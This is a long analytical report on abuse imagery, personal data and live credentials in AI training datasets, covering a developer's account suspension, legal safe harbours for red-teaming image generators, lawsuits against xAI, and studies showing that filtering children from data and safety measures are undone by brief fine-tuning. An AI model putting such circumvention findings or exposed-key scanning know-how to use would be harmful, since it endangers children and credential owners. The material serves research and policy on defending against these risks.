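C3P began investigating NudeNet after a tip from Mark Russo, an independent developer. *A Developer Accidentally Found CSAM in AI Data* (404 Media, December 2025) reports that Russo was building an app that detects nudity on a user's own device and wanted to test it on a standard dataset. He unzipped NudeNet into his Google Drive, and on 31 July 2025 Google suspended his account for containing abuse material.

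The suspension cut Russo off from 14 years of email and from the Google services that ran his apps and earned him advertising money. He appealed the same day, explaining that the images came from a research dataset he had believed contained only adults. Google rejected that appeal and a second one. He also reported the dataset to NCMEC and C3P.

He was still locked out when 404 Media asked Google about the case months later. Google then reviewed the case again and restored the account. A spokesperson said that the images were abuse material, but that Google should have recognised in its earlier review that the upload was not malicious.

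Google's scanner worked as intended, finding abusive images in an ordinary upload that academic users had apparently missed for years. Russo's appeals failed because the reviewers gave too little weight to his explanation. Offenders presumably offer similar explanations, so Google can't believe everyone, but the reviewers could easily have looked up the dataset he named, which was published and had hundreds of citations.

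Russo's is a single case, and 404 Media knew of no other developer whom Google had banned for using NudeNet. He also wasn't looking for abuse images, and the article mentions no criminal charge. Still, he did what a finder is supposed to do and it didn't help him, because the reporting bodies have no say over a company's suspensions. Other developers who hear the story may well delete a suspect dataset quietly instead of reporting it. Anyone testing an image collection from the web should at least keep it out of the cloud account that runs their business, and scan it before unpacking it anywhere.

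Before Russo's case, *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024) described researchers who feared losing their accounts or facing legal action for testing AI systems in good faith. It proposes that AI companies promise not to punish such work. A similar promise from cloud storage companies might have shortened Russo's suspension, but it would not have protected him from prosecution, because a company cannot waive the criminal law.

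### Proposals for a legal safe harbour

Pfefferkorn wants Congress to change the criminal law. Her main concern is with red teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave so that its developer can fix the fault. A tester who makes an image generator produce an abuse image could be prosecuted for creating it. Tech Policy Press' *How Congress Could Stifle the Onslaught of AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* sets out the Stanford recommendation, a safe harbour that would let companies run such tests without fear of prosecution. In January 2026, after users of xAI's chatbot Grok had made sexual images of real people, Pfefferkorn called in the New York Times for immediate hearings on the idea.

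The Pixel Envy blog post *Adequate Red Teaming of A.I. Models Requires Better Policy* agrees that the law should change but doubts that xAI has much interest in a safer model. This is a fair reason not to expect too much of a safe harbour, which would remove an obstacle for careful companies without giving careless ones any incentive to make their models safer.

A safe harbour for model testing would also not protect dataset auditors, who deal with images that already exist. Lawmakers could cover both in one law, but current proposals treat them separately.

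Britain has gone further than the United States on testing models. Lord Hanson, a Home Office minister, wrote in his *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments* (2025) that the law blocks companies from testing whether a model can produce abuse images, or puts them at serious legal risk if they try. The Crime and Policing Act 2026 now allows ministers to create a defence for testers whom the government has authorised. That power took effect on 29 June 2026, but testers can't rely on the defence until ministers have made regulations and authorised them by name.

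The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, expects the government to authorise only a small number of organisations. *Our approach to tackling AI-generated child sexual abuse material* says the institute will help the Home Office design conditions to stop images leaking and to protect the researchers' wellbeing. The IWF's *AI-generated child sexual abuse* welcomes the change but points out that it allows companies to test without requiring them to.

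The Act defines testing as finding out whether a technology can create, or help to create, prohibited material. Scanning a dataset for existing abuse images doesn't obviously fit that definition. A lawyer might argue that a dataset full of such images helps people make more, but I doubt that an auditor would want to rely on that argument.

Auditors in Britain have somewhat better legal defences than those in the United States. Under the Criminal Justice Act 1988, someone charged with possessing an abuse image can argue that they had a legitimate reason to have it. The AI Security Institute's description of possession as illegal "in all contexts" is therefore slightly too strong. But the accused has to prove the defence in court, and many researchers would rather not take that risk.

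The American bill that most directly addresses abuse images in datasets is the *PROACTIV Artificial Intelligence Data Act of 2025*, which Senators John Cornyn, a Republican, and Andy Kim, a Democrat, introduced on 22 July 2025. It would give the National Institute of Standards and Technology a year to write a voluntary framework for detecting, removing and reporting these images in datasets scraped from the web. Courts would have to dismiss claims against AI developers and data collectors for work that follows the framework, unless the developer or collector had been grossly negligent or worse.

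Current law protects providers when they report and preserve images but does not mention searching for them. The bill would fix that gap but has two others.

- An AI developer, under the bill's definition, makes an AI system commercially available, and a data collector specialises in gathering or preparing training data. LAION might count as a data collector. Thiel's team at Stanford, which only checked somebody else's dataset, probably would not.
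- The bill bars any "cause of action", a phrase that usually refers to civil lawsuits. The existing protection for providers explicitly covers criminal charges as well. Someone who followed the framework to the letter might still have to trust prosecutors to leave them alone.

The bill is also unlikely to pass soon. As of June 2026, the tracking site LegiList showed no action on it since the day it was introduced, when the Senate referred it to the Commerce Committee. It will lapse if it has not passed when the current Congress ends in early January 2027. Its sponsors could reintroduce it, and adding independent auditors to the definitions would take a sentence or two.

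### Survivors' lawsuits over training data

Survivors' lawsuits may force companies to examine their training data before Congress requires it. *Former sexual abuse victims say Grok used their images* (Johnson, 2026) reports on a class action filed on 26 August 2026 in the federal court for the Northern District of California. The lead plaintiff, Jane Doe 1, was abused from preschool age by a man who filmed the abuse to distribute online, and the pictures have circulated since at least the early 2000s. She alleges that xAI trained Grok on real abuse images and that Grok has generated new images of her. The complaint describes a class of thousands and seeks damages and court orders to prevent further harm. xAI did not respond to Johnson's request for comment, and no court ruling on the allegations has been reported.

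Her claim about training is partly an inference. According to the complaint, the terms of service allow xAI to train on anything posted on the social network X, so any abuse images posted there over the past year probably went into the model. This is plausible but doesn't show that any particular image got past xAI's filters, if it used any.

The complaint also alleges that known hash values of her images have turned up in deepfakes made with Grok. This would be stronger evidence, but it has more than one possible explanation. A newly generated picture could match an old one only on a perceptual hash, so it would have to look very like the original. A model might produce such a picture because it had memorised the original in training. But Grok can also edit uploaded pictures, so an offender could get the same result by uploading the original, even if the model was never trained on it.

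An earlier class action makes a different claim. *Class action suit against AI makers over deepfake child sexual abuse material* (Huo, 2026) reports that new plaintiffs joined it in July. They accuse SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) and Stability AI, the company behind Stable Diffusion, of making tools that people used to create sexually explicit images of them as children. They can make that case without showing that anyone's abuse images were in the training data.

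Jane Doe 1 does have to show this for the training part of her claim, and Grok's training data is private. If the case gets far enough, the court could order xAI to hand over records or let an expert compare its data with the hashes of her images. With a public dataset, an organisation such as C3P could run that comparison without asking a court.

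## Whether removing images of children stops models producing abuse imagery

Hash matching can find known abuse images in a dataset, but it can't show whether a model trained on that dataset could make new ones. Image generators can combine things that never appeared together in their training data. A model trained on adult pornography and ordinary pictures of children may therefore be able to produce abuse imagery even if its makers deleted every abuse image before training.

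### Two ways a model can gain the ability

Until late 2023, anti-abuse researchers thought that models produced abuse imagery only by combining adult content with ordinary images of children, according to Fortune (2023). *Generative ML and CSAM* (Thiel, Stroebel and Portnoff, 2023), a joint report published that June by the Stanford Internet Observatory and Thorn, described how people working on open-source image models had made adult content increasingly realistic, and how others had used the same models and techniques to produce abuse imagery. Pfefferkorn notes that developers had released the early models with few controls to stop people training them on explicit content.

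Six months later, Thiel's audit of LAION-5B found abuse images in the training data, a more direct route to producing such imagery. Stable Diffusion 1.5 had learned from abuse images, explicit pictures of adults and harmless pictures of children, so its ability to produce abuse imagery could have come from the abuse images, from combining the other two kinds of picture, or from both. Thorn's *Mitigating the risk of generative AI models creating Child Sexual Abuse Materials* (2024) calls removing abuse images from training data necessary but "certainly not sufficient on its own".

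Measuring each route's contribution would mean training models with and without each kind of picture and then trying to make abuse images with them, which almost nobody is allowed to do. Kale, Portnoff and colleagues (2026) write in *Position* that in the United States only law enforcement can legally generate such images, and that police may lack the money or expertise to test models. Hotlines such as NCMEC can hold real abuse images but cannot test what a model produces.

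*How Many Van Goghs Does It Take to Van Gogh?* (2024) reports that image generators began to imitate a person's face or an artist's style after about 200 to 600 training images. The 1,008 abuse images that outside organisations validated for Thiel's audit exceed that range. But a face or a style is narrower than a category of pictures, so the comparison shows only that a thousand images among billions is not obviously too few to matter.

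### The advice to keep the two apart

Thorn's *Safety by Design for Generative AI* (2024), written with the nonprofit All Tech Is Human and several AI companies, recommends that developers of open-source models do their best not to train the same model on both adult sexual content and pictures of children. It also recommends that anyone building a model that makes people look younger leave adult sexual content out of the training data entirely.

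Ten companies, including Google, Meta, OpenAI and Stability AI, initially committed to the principles in that document. The principles are looser than the recommendation because companies agree only to "address the risk" of having both kinds of content in a training dataset, which a company could try to do by blocking outputs instead. The recommendation covers only open-source models, presumably because a company that runs its own service can check what people ask for and what they receive.

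Kale and colleagues used photographs of celebrities to test whether models can combine features that appear only separately in their training data. They trained models on 4,000 pictures of people with a given hair colour and no glasses, plus a varying number of pictures of people with glasses and a different hair colour. No training picture combined the first hair colour with glasses. About 0.1% of the model's images showed a blonde person wearing glasses when the training set included 750 pictures of people with glasses, and 1.5% did when it included 1,000.

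This apparent threshold, below which the model hardly ever makes the combination, depended on how the team drew images from the model. In a second test, with black hair and a different way of drawing images, 64 pictures of glasses produced the combination in 9% of images, and 250 produced it in 27%. A developer who tested only ordinary use could conclude that the model was safe when a more persistent user would find that it wasn't.

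### Defining success as a game

*Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation* (Creţu, Kireev and colleagues, 2025) is the most thorough test of removing images of children from training data. It defines safety as a game between a model's developer and someone trying to misuse the model. The misuser can first alter the model if they have access to its parameters. They then ask it for an image, and win the round if the image has the properties they wanted.

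A model that produced the wanted image once in a thousand attempts would be of little use to a casual user but would not stop a determined one, so the researchers measure how many attempts it takes to get the image. If each attempt succeeds with probability *r*, the chance of at least one success in *n* independent attempts is 1 − (1 − *r*)ⁿ. The difficulty, *Q*, is the smallest *n* for which this chance is at least 95%. A model that produces the wanted image 23% of the time has a *Q* of 12.

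The developer then chooses how long the model should resist misuse, such as 20 years. The time spent altering the model, plus *Q* times the time needed to make and judge one image, should be at least that long. If an attempt takes a minute, 20 years allows about 10.5 million attempts, so the success rate would have to be below roughly 1 in 3.5 million. For an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, the developer should aim to make altering it about as much work as training a new model.

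### What the detectors missed

Creţu and colleagues tried more than 20 automatic methods of finding images of children so that developers could filter them out. The methods examined the picture, the caption or both. The researchers defined a child as anyone under 18, and included drawings and pictures showing only part of the body.

On one labelled sample, the best method caught 93.9% of the pictures of children, but it also flagged 35% of the pictures of people that contained no child. A different method did best on a second sample, catching 92.4%, but running it on the whole dataset was estimated to take 11,920 days and cost $23,400. The team instead used the method that did best on the first sample, which caught 87.3% on the second.

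Researchers filtered two datasets of captioned web images, CC3M and LAION-Face, to remove images of children. The filter removed about 27% of each dataset, although children appeared in only about 7% of CC3M and 12% of LAION-Face. By these estimates, roughly three quarters of the images removed from CC3M did not show a child. The filter still missed at least 9,800 images of children in CC3M and about 519,000 in LAION-Face.

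Both numbers are far above the 200 to 600 images that models needed to imitate a face or a style. If a few hundred images were also enough for a model to learn to depict children, a filter would have to catch about 99.6% of the children in CC3M and more than 99.98% of those in LAION-Face. In a dataset of billions of images, it would have to catch almost every child.

### The test with glasses

The researchers could not legally or ethically test for abuse imagery, so they used a harmless substitute, a child wearing glasses. Like sexual content, glasses change how a person looks and can affect whether a viewer sees a child. They trained image generators on the filtered and unfiltered versions of each dataset, keeping everything else as similar as possible. Paid raters judged whether the images showed a child wearing glasses and how old the child looked.

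| | CC3M | LAION-Face |
|---|---|---|
| Images before filtering | 2.3 million | 34.3 million |
| Attempts needed after filtering | 12 | 9 |
| Attempts needed by a more determined user | 9 | 7 |
| Extra attempts after fine-tuning, compared with the unfiltered model | 1 | 0 |
| Average apparent age, unfiltered | 7.6 | 7.4 |
| Average apparent age, filtered | 15.0 | 15.4 |
| Average apparent age, filtered then fine-tuned | 11.3 | 9.9 |

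Filtering made raters clearly less confident that the models' images showed a child with glasses, and the children they did see looked about seven years older. But a person who looks 15 is still a child, and a user can make a dozen attempts in minutes.

Creţu and colleagues expect filtering to protect even less at commercial scale, because more images of children remain after filtering a larger dataset and larger models are better at combining concepts. The lower numbers for LAION-Face only weakly support this. All of its pictures contain faces, and the filter missed a larger share of the children in it, so size may not explain the difference.

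Fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a small set of pictures, undid most of the remaining protection. The team used 1,000 ordinary pictures of children, none of them chosen for showing glasses, and the training took 16 minutes on one graphics processor.

The team also tuned models to generate images of three particular child actors. Filtering made no significant difference to whether raters recognised the child or saw glasses in the image. The test used five raters from the team's own circle and 30 images per condition, so it could have missed a modest effect.

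Better detectors would not solve the fine-tuning problem. To imitate a perfect filter, the researchers tested Stable Diffusion 1.4 with Sprigatito, a Pokémon character that did not exist when the model was trained. They could not get a picture of it from the original model. After they fine-tuned the model on 200 pictures of Sprigatito, 87 of 100 generated images showed the character wearing glasses. The count was 85 when they scrambled the character's name so that the model could not use "gatito", the Spanish word for kitten, within it.

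The main doubt about these results is whether glasses are a good substitute for sexual content. Glasses are common on people of every age and cover little of the face, so a model may combine them with a child more easily than it combines sexual content with a child. If so, filtering would give more protection than the figure of a dozen attempts suggests. Creţu and colleagues accept that the results may not carry over to abuse imagery, and they cannot check. The fine-tuning results seem safer to generalise, since a user who can add one missing subject in minutes can probably add another, but that is also an inference.

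### What a dataset without children loses

A filter that removed every image of a child would leave a model unable to draw a family dinner, a classroom or a vaccination poster. Existing filters cause smaller and odder changes. Creţu and colleagues prompted their models with "playground", "mother" and "woman". The filtered LAION-Face model was worse than the unfiltered one at producing playgrounds, probably because most playground pictures in the original dataset had children in them. Filtered models produced older-looking mothers, and the filtered LAION-Face model more often showed women and mothers in a stylised form such as a painting.

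A standard measure of overall image quality barely reflected the distortions. The researchers also trained models using a filter that made fewer false matches. This fixed some of the distortions but introduced others, so the false matches were not the only cause.

Medical uses pose a harder problem. Kale and colleagues give children's medical imagery as an example of material that is difficult to separate from what a filter should remove. A photograph of a rash on an infant's body might trigger a nudity detector, a child detector, or both, but a model meant to help paediatricians needs such photographs. A hospital could add them back by fine-tuning, but filtering also does little to stop others from adding back removed material the same way.

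Thorn concedes that cleaning a dataset too thoroughly can reduce a model's unrelated abilities. It suggests technical remedies, but none would let a model draw children if it has no way to learn about them.

### What each degree of filtering gains a publisher

How much filtering is justified depends on whether a dataset's publisher wants to avoid handing out abuse images or to limit what other people's models can make.

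Deleting matches with known abuse images serves the first aim directly, because each deletion removes a record of a child's abuse from every future copy of the dataset, however it is used. It also prevents a model from memorising that picture, which image generators sometimes do. It does not stop a model from producing abuse imagery by combining what it learned from other images.

Deleting adult sexual content as well should remove some abuse images that are on no hash list, because a detector of sexual content can flag them without estimating anyone's age. It also removes one of the two kinds of content that a model can combine to produce abuse imagery. Little data would be lost, since LAION's classifier tagged only about 3% of LAION-5B as unsafe. However, researchers showed that Stable Diffusion 2 could still produce explicit pictures, even though its developers had left out the images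 that scored highest for sexual content.

Deleting images of children instead of adult content would also remove most abuse images, because every one of them depicts a child. Creţu and colleagues chose this approach because "child" is easier to define than "sexually explicit conduct". But it removed more than a quarter of each dataset and made misuse only slightly harder. For a general collection of web images, deleting the adult content is the better choice. For a collection of adult pornography, the publisher should exclude images of anyone who might be under age.

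Removing all images of people is the only filtering that has clearly worked against direct requests. Creţu and colleagues cite an earlier model whose developers did this and then could not get it to draw people. Few users would want a general image generator with that limit. Kale and colleagues cite studies in which filtering, including of dangerous technical text, reduced what language models could do. Those results may not carry over to image models, because a language model may not regain a filtered subject as easily as an image model regains the ability to draw faces.

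How much this limits later models depends on who controls them. On a company's own service, each attempt gives the company another chance to notice the misuse, although a determined user can open several accounts. Nobody controls the use of an open-weight model. Thorn reports that the models offenders use most are ones hobbyists trained further on adult sexual content. It thinks cleaner original data would have had limited effect unless those hobbyists had cleaned their data too.

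Hobbyists may struggle to get the tools for this, so Thorn suggests that larger institutions match and filter datasets, have outsiders audit them, and then publish them. This would not stop anyone from adding the missing images, but it would keep people from training on abuse images by accident.

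## Finding and removing personal data and passwords

Dataset makers can check for known abuse images against lists kept by child protection organisations, but no such list exists for personal data. They have to recognise it by its form, such as the layout of an email address, a word that looks like a surname, or a face. Audits of published datasets show that they miss a lot of it.

### The audit of CommonPool

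Hong and colleagues audited CommonPool, the list of 12.8 billion image links, in April 2025 by downloading its smallest version, a random 0.1% sample of 12.8 million items. They used software to read text in the images, then ran Presidio, Microsoft's open-source detector of personal data, on that text and the captions. Presidio often mistook random strings of digits for account or identity numbers, so the team used its flags only to choose which documents to check, and people checked them before counting them.

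Researchers found images in CommonPool of payment cards showing the holder's name and security code, driving licences, passports from several countries, birth certificates and US social security numbers. One picture showed an unconscious child in a hospital bed, with the child's full name and condition in the caption. The researchers traced one social security number, on a military document, to a social media account in the person's own name. CommonPool had collected the picture of the document from a different image-hosting site, so deleting the original post would not have removed it.

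To measure CVs more systematically, the team searched for words such as "resume" and "cover letter" and found 3,770 images, of which 3,634 still downloaded. Removing illegible, irrelevant and obviously fake documents left 805. The researchers then looked for each applicant online and counted 168 CVs for which a LinkedIn profile or news article gave the same name and at least three other matching details.

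Of those 168 CVs, 112 gave a physical address. Some gave the applicant's religion, disability, criminal record or children's birth dates. Nearly two thirds of the images came from Bing and Pinterest servers, which mostly hold copies of pictures first posted elsewhere, so many applicants may not know that their CV is there.

### From the sample to the whole

Hong and colleagues scaled up two of their counts to estimate totals for the whole dataset. The second column covers human faces that CommonPool's blurring tool missed.

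| | CVs of people found online | Images with missed faces |
|---|---|---|
| Images checked | 12.8 million | 100,000 |
| Found | 168 | 854 |
| Multiply by | 1,000 | 128,000 |
| Estimate for the whole dataset | 168,000 | 109 million |
| 95% range | 136,000 to 200,000 | 100 to 119 million |

The estimates have ranges because another random sample would have given slightly different counts. For rare items, the standard error of a count (the typical size of this random variation) is about the square root of the count, or 13 for 168 CVs. A 95% range normally extends 1.96 standard errors either way, which would put the lower ends at about 142,000 CVs and 102 million images with missed faces. But the team made several estimates, which raises the chance that at least one range misses the true value, so they widened the ranges to about 2.5 standard errors either way.

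The ranges don't account for CVs the search missed. The text-reading software recognised only 68% of the words in a test on 100 images, the search was mainly in English, and applicants without a public profile failed the final check. The 805 CVs that looked genuine would scale up to about 800,000. These are counts of images, and some CVs appear more than once, so the number of people is smaller. The 136,000 figure is best read as a cautious minimum for the number of images.

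### What face blurring misses

CommonPool's makers ran a face detector on the images and published the position of every face it found. The download program blurs those areas unless the user turns blurring off. To check for missed faces, Hong and colleagues ran Amazon's commercial face detector on 100,000 random images. In 1,445 of them, Amazon's detector found a face where CommonPool's had found none. The researchers looked at all 1,445 and found 854 with human faces, 357 with drawings and 234 with no face.

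CommonPool's face detector found faces in about 25,000 of the 100,000 images and missed them in 854, so by these counts it overlooked about 3.3% of the images with faces. That rate is not especially bad, but across the dataset's 12.8 billion images it would mean more than 100 million with undetected faces.

Most of the missed faces covered less than 400 square pixels, about 20 by 20, which makes them hard to recognise. But 52 of the 854 images also included a name, and 48 clearly showed a child under 13. Scaled up, each of these groups would contain more than six million images.

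Publishing the positions of faces gives a ready-made index to anyone who wants to collect faces. CommonPool's makers could not have blurred the pictures before release, because they published links to the pictures and not the files. Blurring a face also does not remove the person's name if the caption includes it.

Cameras can also write hidden tags into image files, including the time and place of the photo. In the 12.8 million sampled items, about 102,000 images had location tags. The team checked 5,000 of these and found precise coordinates in 28.6%, which would mean roughly 29 million such images in the whole dataset. About 6% of those with precise coordinates also had a full name in their tags. CommonPool's download program saves these tags by default. It should delete them, since training an image model requires only the picture and caption.

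### Working passwords in a web crawl

Passwords and access keys get into web crawls because developers leave them in the code of web pages. Leon (2025), in *Research finds 12,000 'Live' API Keys and Passwords in DeepSeek's Training Data*, scanned Common Crawl's December 2024 archive, which holds 400 terabytes from 2.67 billion pages. Leon works for Truffle Security, which makes TruffleHog, the scanner used in the study. TruffleHog searches for strings in the formats that services use for their keys, then tries each one on the matching service. A key counted as live only if the service accepted it.

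The scan found 11,908 live credentials on 2.76 million pages, about one in every 970 pages scanned. Of these credentials, 63% appeared on more than one page. One key for Walk Score, which rates how walkable a neighbourhood is, appeared 57,029 times across 1,871 subdomains.

The title overstates the finding, because Leon scanned Common Crawl and not the data that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained on. Many of the keys were in HTML and JavaScript, and developers who extract only the readable text, as FineWeb's makers did, would probably discard most of them. But anyone can download the raw crawl and run the same scan.

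Demir, Vekaria and colleagues (2026) criticise Leon's scan in *Keys on Doormats* for two reasons. The scan missed most exposed keys because a crawl archive holds each page as the server first sent it, without the scripts that a browser then loads. Leon also overcounted by not separating dangerous keys from those that services expect to be public. The Walk Score key, copied across thousands of pages, may be one of the harmless ones.

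Demir and colleagues scanned the home pages of about 10 million popular websites, including the scripts they load. They found about 2 million strings that looked like keys for 14 services, but only 1,748 worked. Nearly all the false matches came from the scanner's pattern for GitHub keys, which accepts any string of 40 hexadecimal characters. It matched 1.9 million strings, of which 119 were working keys. Telegram's keys have a much more distinctive format, and 186 of 219 matches worked.

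A count made without this test can be much higher. *Secrets That Survive Everything* (2026) cites a December 2025 scan by the security company Intruder that found about 42,000 exposed tokens in 5 million web applications. Intruder searched for 334 types of credential, so the two totals are not comparable.

A dataset's maker can mask every string that looks like a key without testing whether it works. Most of the 2 million such strings were things like tracking codes, which a language model doesn't need. Testing the keys helps in deciding whom to warn, but it means logging in with somebody else's key. Demir and colleagues first checked that their tests could not change anything or collect private data.

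### Why a key can be cancelled and a face cannot

When a service cancels a key, every copy of it immediately stops working, including those in datasets people downloaded years ago. Credentials are therefore the only kind of harmful material that a publisher can help make safe after release without recalling the data.

Someone has to notice an exposed key before it can be cancelled. Demir and colleagues found that the working keys had been exposed for an average of 12 months. They emailed 2,435 organisations, and about half of the keys were gone within two weeks. Leon decided that persuading some 12,000 website owners to act was impractical, and instead contacted the companies that had issued the most affected keys. Those companies cancelled or replaced several thousand. A publisher could do the same before releasing a dataset, while the keys are still hard to find.

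An exposed identity document is harder to make safe than an exposed payment card. A bank can replace the card, but a new passport, even with a new number, will show the same birth date and birthplace, which other organisations may use to check who someone is. A photograph of a face is harder still to make safe, because software can match it to newer photographs.

### Children's photographs in LAION-5B

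Human Rights Watch (2024) reported in June that it had found 170 photographs of Brazilian children through LAION-5B. The caption and the information stored in one photograph revealed the names of a two-year-old girl and her newborn sister, and the exact hospital where the baby was born. In July, Human Rights Watch's *Australia* (2024) reported 190 more photographs, of Australian children. The caption on a photograph of two boys gave their full names, their ages (three and four) and their preschool in Perth.

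Many of the photographs came from family blogs or school websites, where few people would have seen them. One was a frame from a YouTube video that its creator had set to "unlisted", which keeps a video out of search results but lets anyone with the link watch it.

Human Rights Watch reviewed fewer than 0.0001% of LAION-5B's 5.85 billion entries, which is fewer than 5,850. The 170 photos of Brazilian children it found can't be used to estimate how many are in the whole dataset, because the researchers were evidently searching for such children and not sampling at random. The finding does show that identifiable children were easy to find.

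Human Rights Watch's *720 Australian and Brazilian Children Better Protected from AI Misuse* (2024) counts 362 Australian and 358 Brazilian children in the photographs. Human Rights Watch had sent LAION 399 links. LAION says that only some of these led to private information, but it removed every match from the corrected dataset to be safe. Human Rights Watch confirmed the removal and acknowledged that it could do the research only because the dataset was open.

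LAION also argued that families should take the pictures off the web because this would protect them most. This is partly right, because deleting only the dataset's link leaves the photograph online, where another crawler can collect it. But taking down the original doesn't remove copies on other sites, and the parents could not have known that LAION-5B included the picture until someone told them.

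LAION and Human Rights Watch also disagree about whether models trained on LAION-5B can reproduce personal data exactly. Hong and colleagues cite studies in which researchers got Stable Diffusion and Imagen to produce near-copies of training images, so LAION is wrong if it means that models never do this. A model is probably much less likely to reproduce a family photograph that appears only once in its training data than one that appears hundreds of times.

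More recent misuse often needs no training dataset. Human Rights Watch (2026) says Australia's online safety regulator received more than 100 reports between January and March 2026 about anonymous accounts misusing pictures from schools' websites and social media. Much of the content was AI-generated, including sexualised deepfakes of children and staff. The offenders took the pictures directly from the schools' pages, so removing links from LAION-5B would not have stopped them. Removing the links does keep strangers from finding the children's names and pictures in the dataset.

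### What text filters catch

The simplest way to remove personal data from text is pattern matching, which searches for strings with a particular structure, such as the @ sign and domain name in an email address. *What's In My Big Data?* (2023), a study of ten training datasets, looked only for email addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses (the numbers that identify devices on the internet), because their formats are fairly standard.

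Penedo and colleagues do even less for FineWeb, masking only email addresses and public IP addresses. *EngGPT2* (2026), which describes a model trained partly on FineWeb's multilingual successor, warns that the same treatment may leave names and phone numbers in the text. *WanJuan-CC* (2024) describes another dataset from Common Crawl, whose makers also masked phone numbers, passport, identity card and bank account numbers, locations and physical addresses. But physical addresses have no single format, so the masking will have missed some.

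*The Moltbook Files* (2026) used Presidio and three custom patterns to mask sensitive data in posts from Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. It masked 13,373 items, including 140 passwords and 48 access keys, though more than half were cryptocurrency addresses. The patterns for keys and passwords are narrow. The key pattern looks for the prefix "sk-", so it would miss an Amazon key that begins with "AKIA". The password pattern looks for text after the word "password" or an abbreviation of it, so it would miss a password listed beside a username without that label. The paper also masked 541 apparent social security numbers, but AI agents seem unlikely to have posted that many real ones, and Presidio is prone to mistaking other numbers for them.

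Names have no fixed pattern, so finding them takes a name recogniser, a model trained on text in which people have marked the names. It uses context to judge whether "Rose" is a person or a flower. Microsoft's Presidio combines a recogniser with patterns, but it still misses some names and removes some harmless text. *Utility-Preserving De-Identification for Math Tutoring* (2026) checked transcripts that an education company had cleaned with Presidio and found 159 messages with names the tool had missed. Of the 4,648 redacted messages, 65% had lost some harmless text. Maths lessons are full of numbers that can look like personal data, so Presidio may do better on ordinary prose.

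Researchers often rate these tools by F1, a score from 0 to 1 that is high only when both precision (the share of flagged items that are real) and recall (the share of real items that are flagged) are high. *Fine-Tuning Over Architectural Complexity* (2026) tested published detectors on a collection of ten datasets with many types of personal data, and the best one scored 0.17. A model trained on the collection scored 0.65. The published detectors scored low partly because they were tested on types of data they were never built to find, but someone using them to clean a web crawl would have the same problem.

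*PRvL* (2025) finds that a recogniser trained on English does poorly on Spanish. FineWeb2 covers more than 1,000 languages, and most of them probably have no good recogniser.

A detector works better when it is trained on the kind of data it will clean. The code-writing model StarCoder learned from The Stack, a public collection of source code, and researchers trained a detector for it on labelled examples of personal data in code. *StarCoder* (2023) reports F1 scores above 0.90 for names, emails and IP addresses, but only 0.73 for passwords, since a password can be almost any string. The team replaced IP addresses with made-up ones, and replaced names, emails, keys and passwords with markers for their type, so the model could still learn where a password belongs.

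Redaction can also have side effects. Hong and colleagues cite work suggesting that when developers remove some personal data, a model may memorise more of what is left. If so, a partly cleaned dataset could increase the risk to people whose details the filter missed. Developers still have reason to remove personal data, but this risk is a reason to test the filter on a sample of the actual data and publish its error rates.

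### Opt-outs

Besides filtering out types of data, dataset makers can offer an opt-out, which lets people ask for particular data to be removed. FineWeb2's makers provide a form for personal data requests, according to *EngGPT2*. To use it, people must know that the dataset exists and that they are in it, and few will. The children pictured in LAION-5B, for example, depended on researchers to find their images.

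Website owners can opt out in bulk with a robots.txt file, which lists the pages crawlers should not visit. Many owners began blocking AI crawlers only in 2023, after earlier crawls had copied their pages. *Apertus* (2025), a paper on an open Swiss language model, describes applying these blocks retroactively. If a site now blocks popular AI crawlers, the developers remove its pages from every crawl back to 2013. Any dataset publisher that knows the dates of its crawls could do the same.

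The method works less well for images. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) considered two rules for filtering MINT-1T, a large public dataset of images and text. Removing only websites known to refuse AI crawlers would discard about 2% of the dataset, while keeping only websites covered by the team's database of robots.txt files would discard about 96%. Most of the images therefore come from websites whose wishes the team didn't know. The first rule treats these websites as if they allowed AI crawlers, and the second treats them as if they refused.

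Some image datasets record only the address of the hosting service, and the team notes that it cannot apply a website's opt-out to these. Hong and colleagues found that CommonPool's download program obeys refusals attached to individual images but ignores robots.txt, so a website owner would have to mark every picture separately.

Even a perfect robots.txt system would protect website owners more than the people in the pictures, because someone whose CV appears on Pinterest's servers has no say over Pinterest's robots.txt file.

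### Whether scraped data counts as public

Publishers of web datasets often point out that everything in them was already public. Whether this works as a legal defence depends on where the publisher and users are. California and Oregon exempt "publicly available" information from their privacy laws, but European law has no general exemption of this kind.

Hong and colleagues, who include legal scholars, argue that the American exemptions don't cover CommonPool. Under California's law, a company needs a "reasonable basis" to believe that the person lawfully made the information public, or that it came from widely distributed media. Oregon's law is similar. They argue that a crawler's users have no reasonable basis for believing either about any particular item, because the crawler copies billions of pages without checking who posted them or for whom. California's exemption also excludes information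 that someone shared with a restricted audience.

One of their examples is a photo of a couple with a caption that names a high school student at an LGBTQ event. The student had given the photo to a news site for an article about them. That consent hardly extends to a table that lets strangers search for names alongside sexual orientation.

The argument is most convincing for identity documents, since few people mean to publish the security code of their payment card. For ordinary web pages, a company could reply that it can reasonably treat a page as public if anyone can open it without a password, and that the law doesn't require it to check each item. Hong and colleagues concede that news content and some public posts could be exempt, and that a picture from a public Instagram profile might be exempt under Oregon's law. They also want state legislatures to rewrite the exemption to exclude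 indiscriminate scraping, which suggests that the current wording doesn't clearly exclude it.

The proposed wording would make companies prove that a person knowingly allowed unrestricted reuse and that the website's terms permitted scraping. Almost no web dataset could meet that standard. Read literally, the wording could also apply to search engines and web archives, unless another exemption protected them. A narrower rule that kept identity documents, children's data and pages behind a login out of datasets would cover the worst cases in the audit with less harm to legitimate uses.

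These laws may not apply to a dataset's publisher. California's applies to for-profit businesses above a certain size, so it probably doesn't cover the academics who compiled CommonPool. Oregon's covers many nonprofits, but generally only those that handle the data of at least 100,000 residents. The laws are more likely to cover a large company that trains on the dataset, which would then have to answer people's requests to delete their data.

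### The European position

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers any information about an identifiable person, including a photograph on a public blog. It applies to LAION, which is German. It can also apply to an American publisher if its scraping amounts to monitoring people in Europe. Regulators decided that this was true of Clearview AI, which built a face recognition service from scraped photographs.

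The GDPR requires a legal basis for handling personal data. Asking billions of people for consent is impossible, so dataset makers usually rely on "legitimate interests". This basis requires a lawful purpose, a real need for the data, and a purpose that outweighs the harm to the people concerned. Hong and colleagues think CommonPool may fail the last requirement because it includes sensitive data and people had no reason to expect this use. Many of the CVs were online before 2022, when few people had heard of generative AI.

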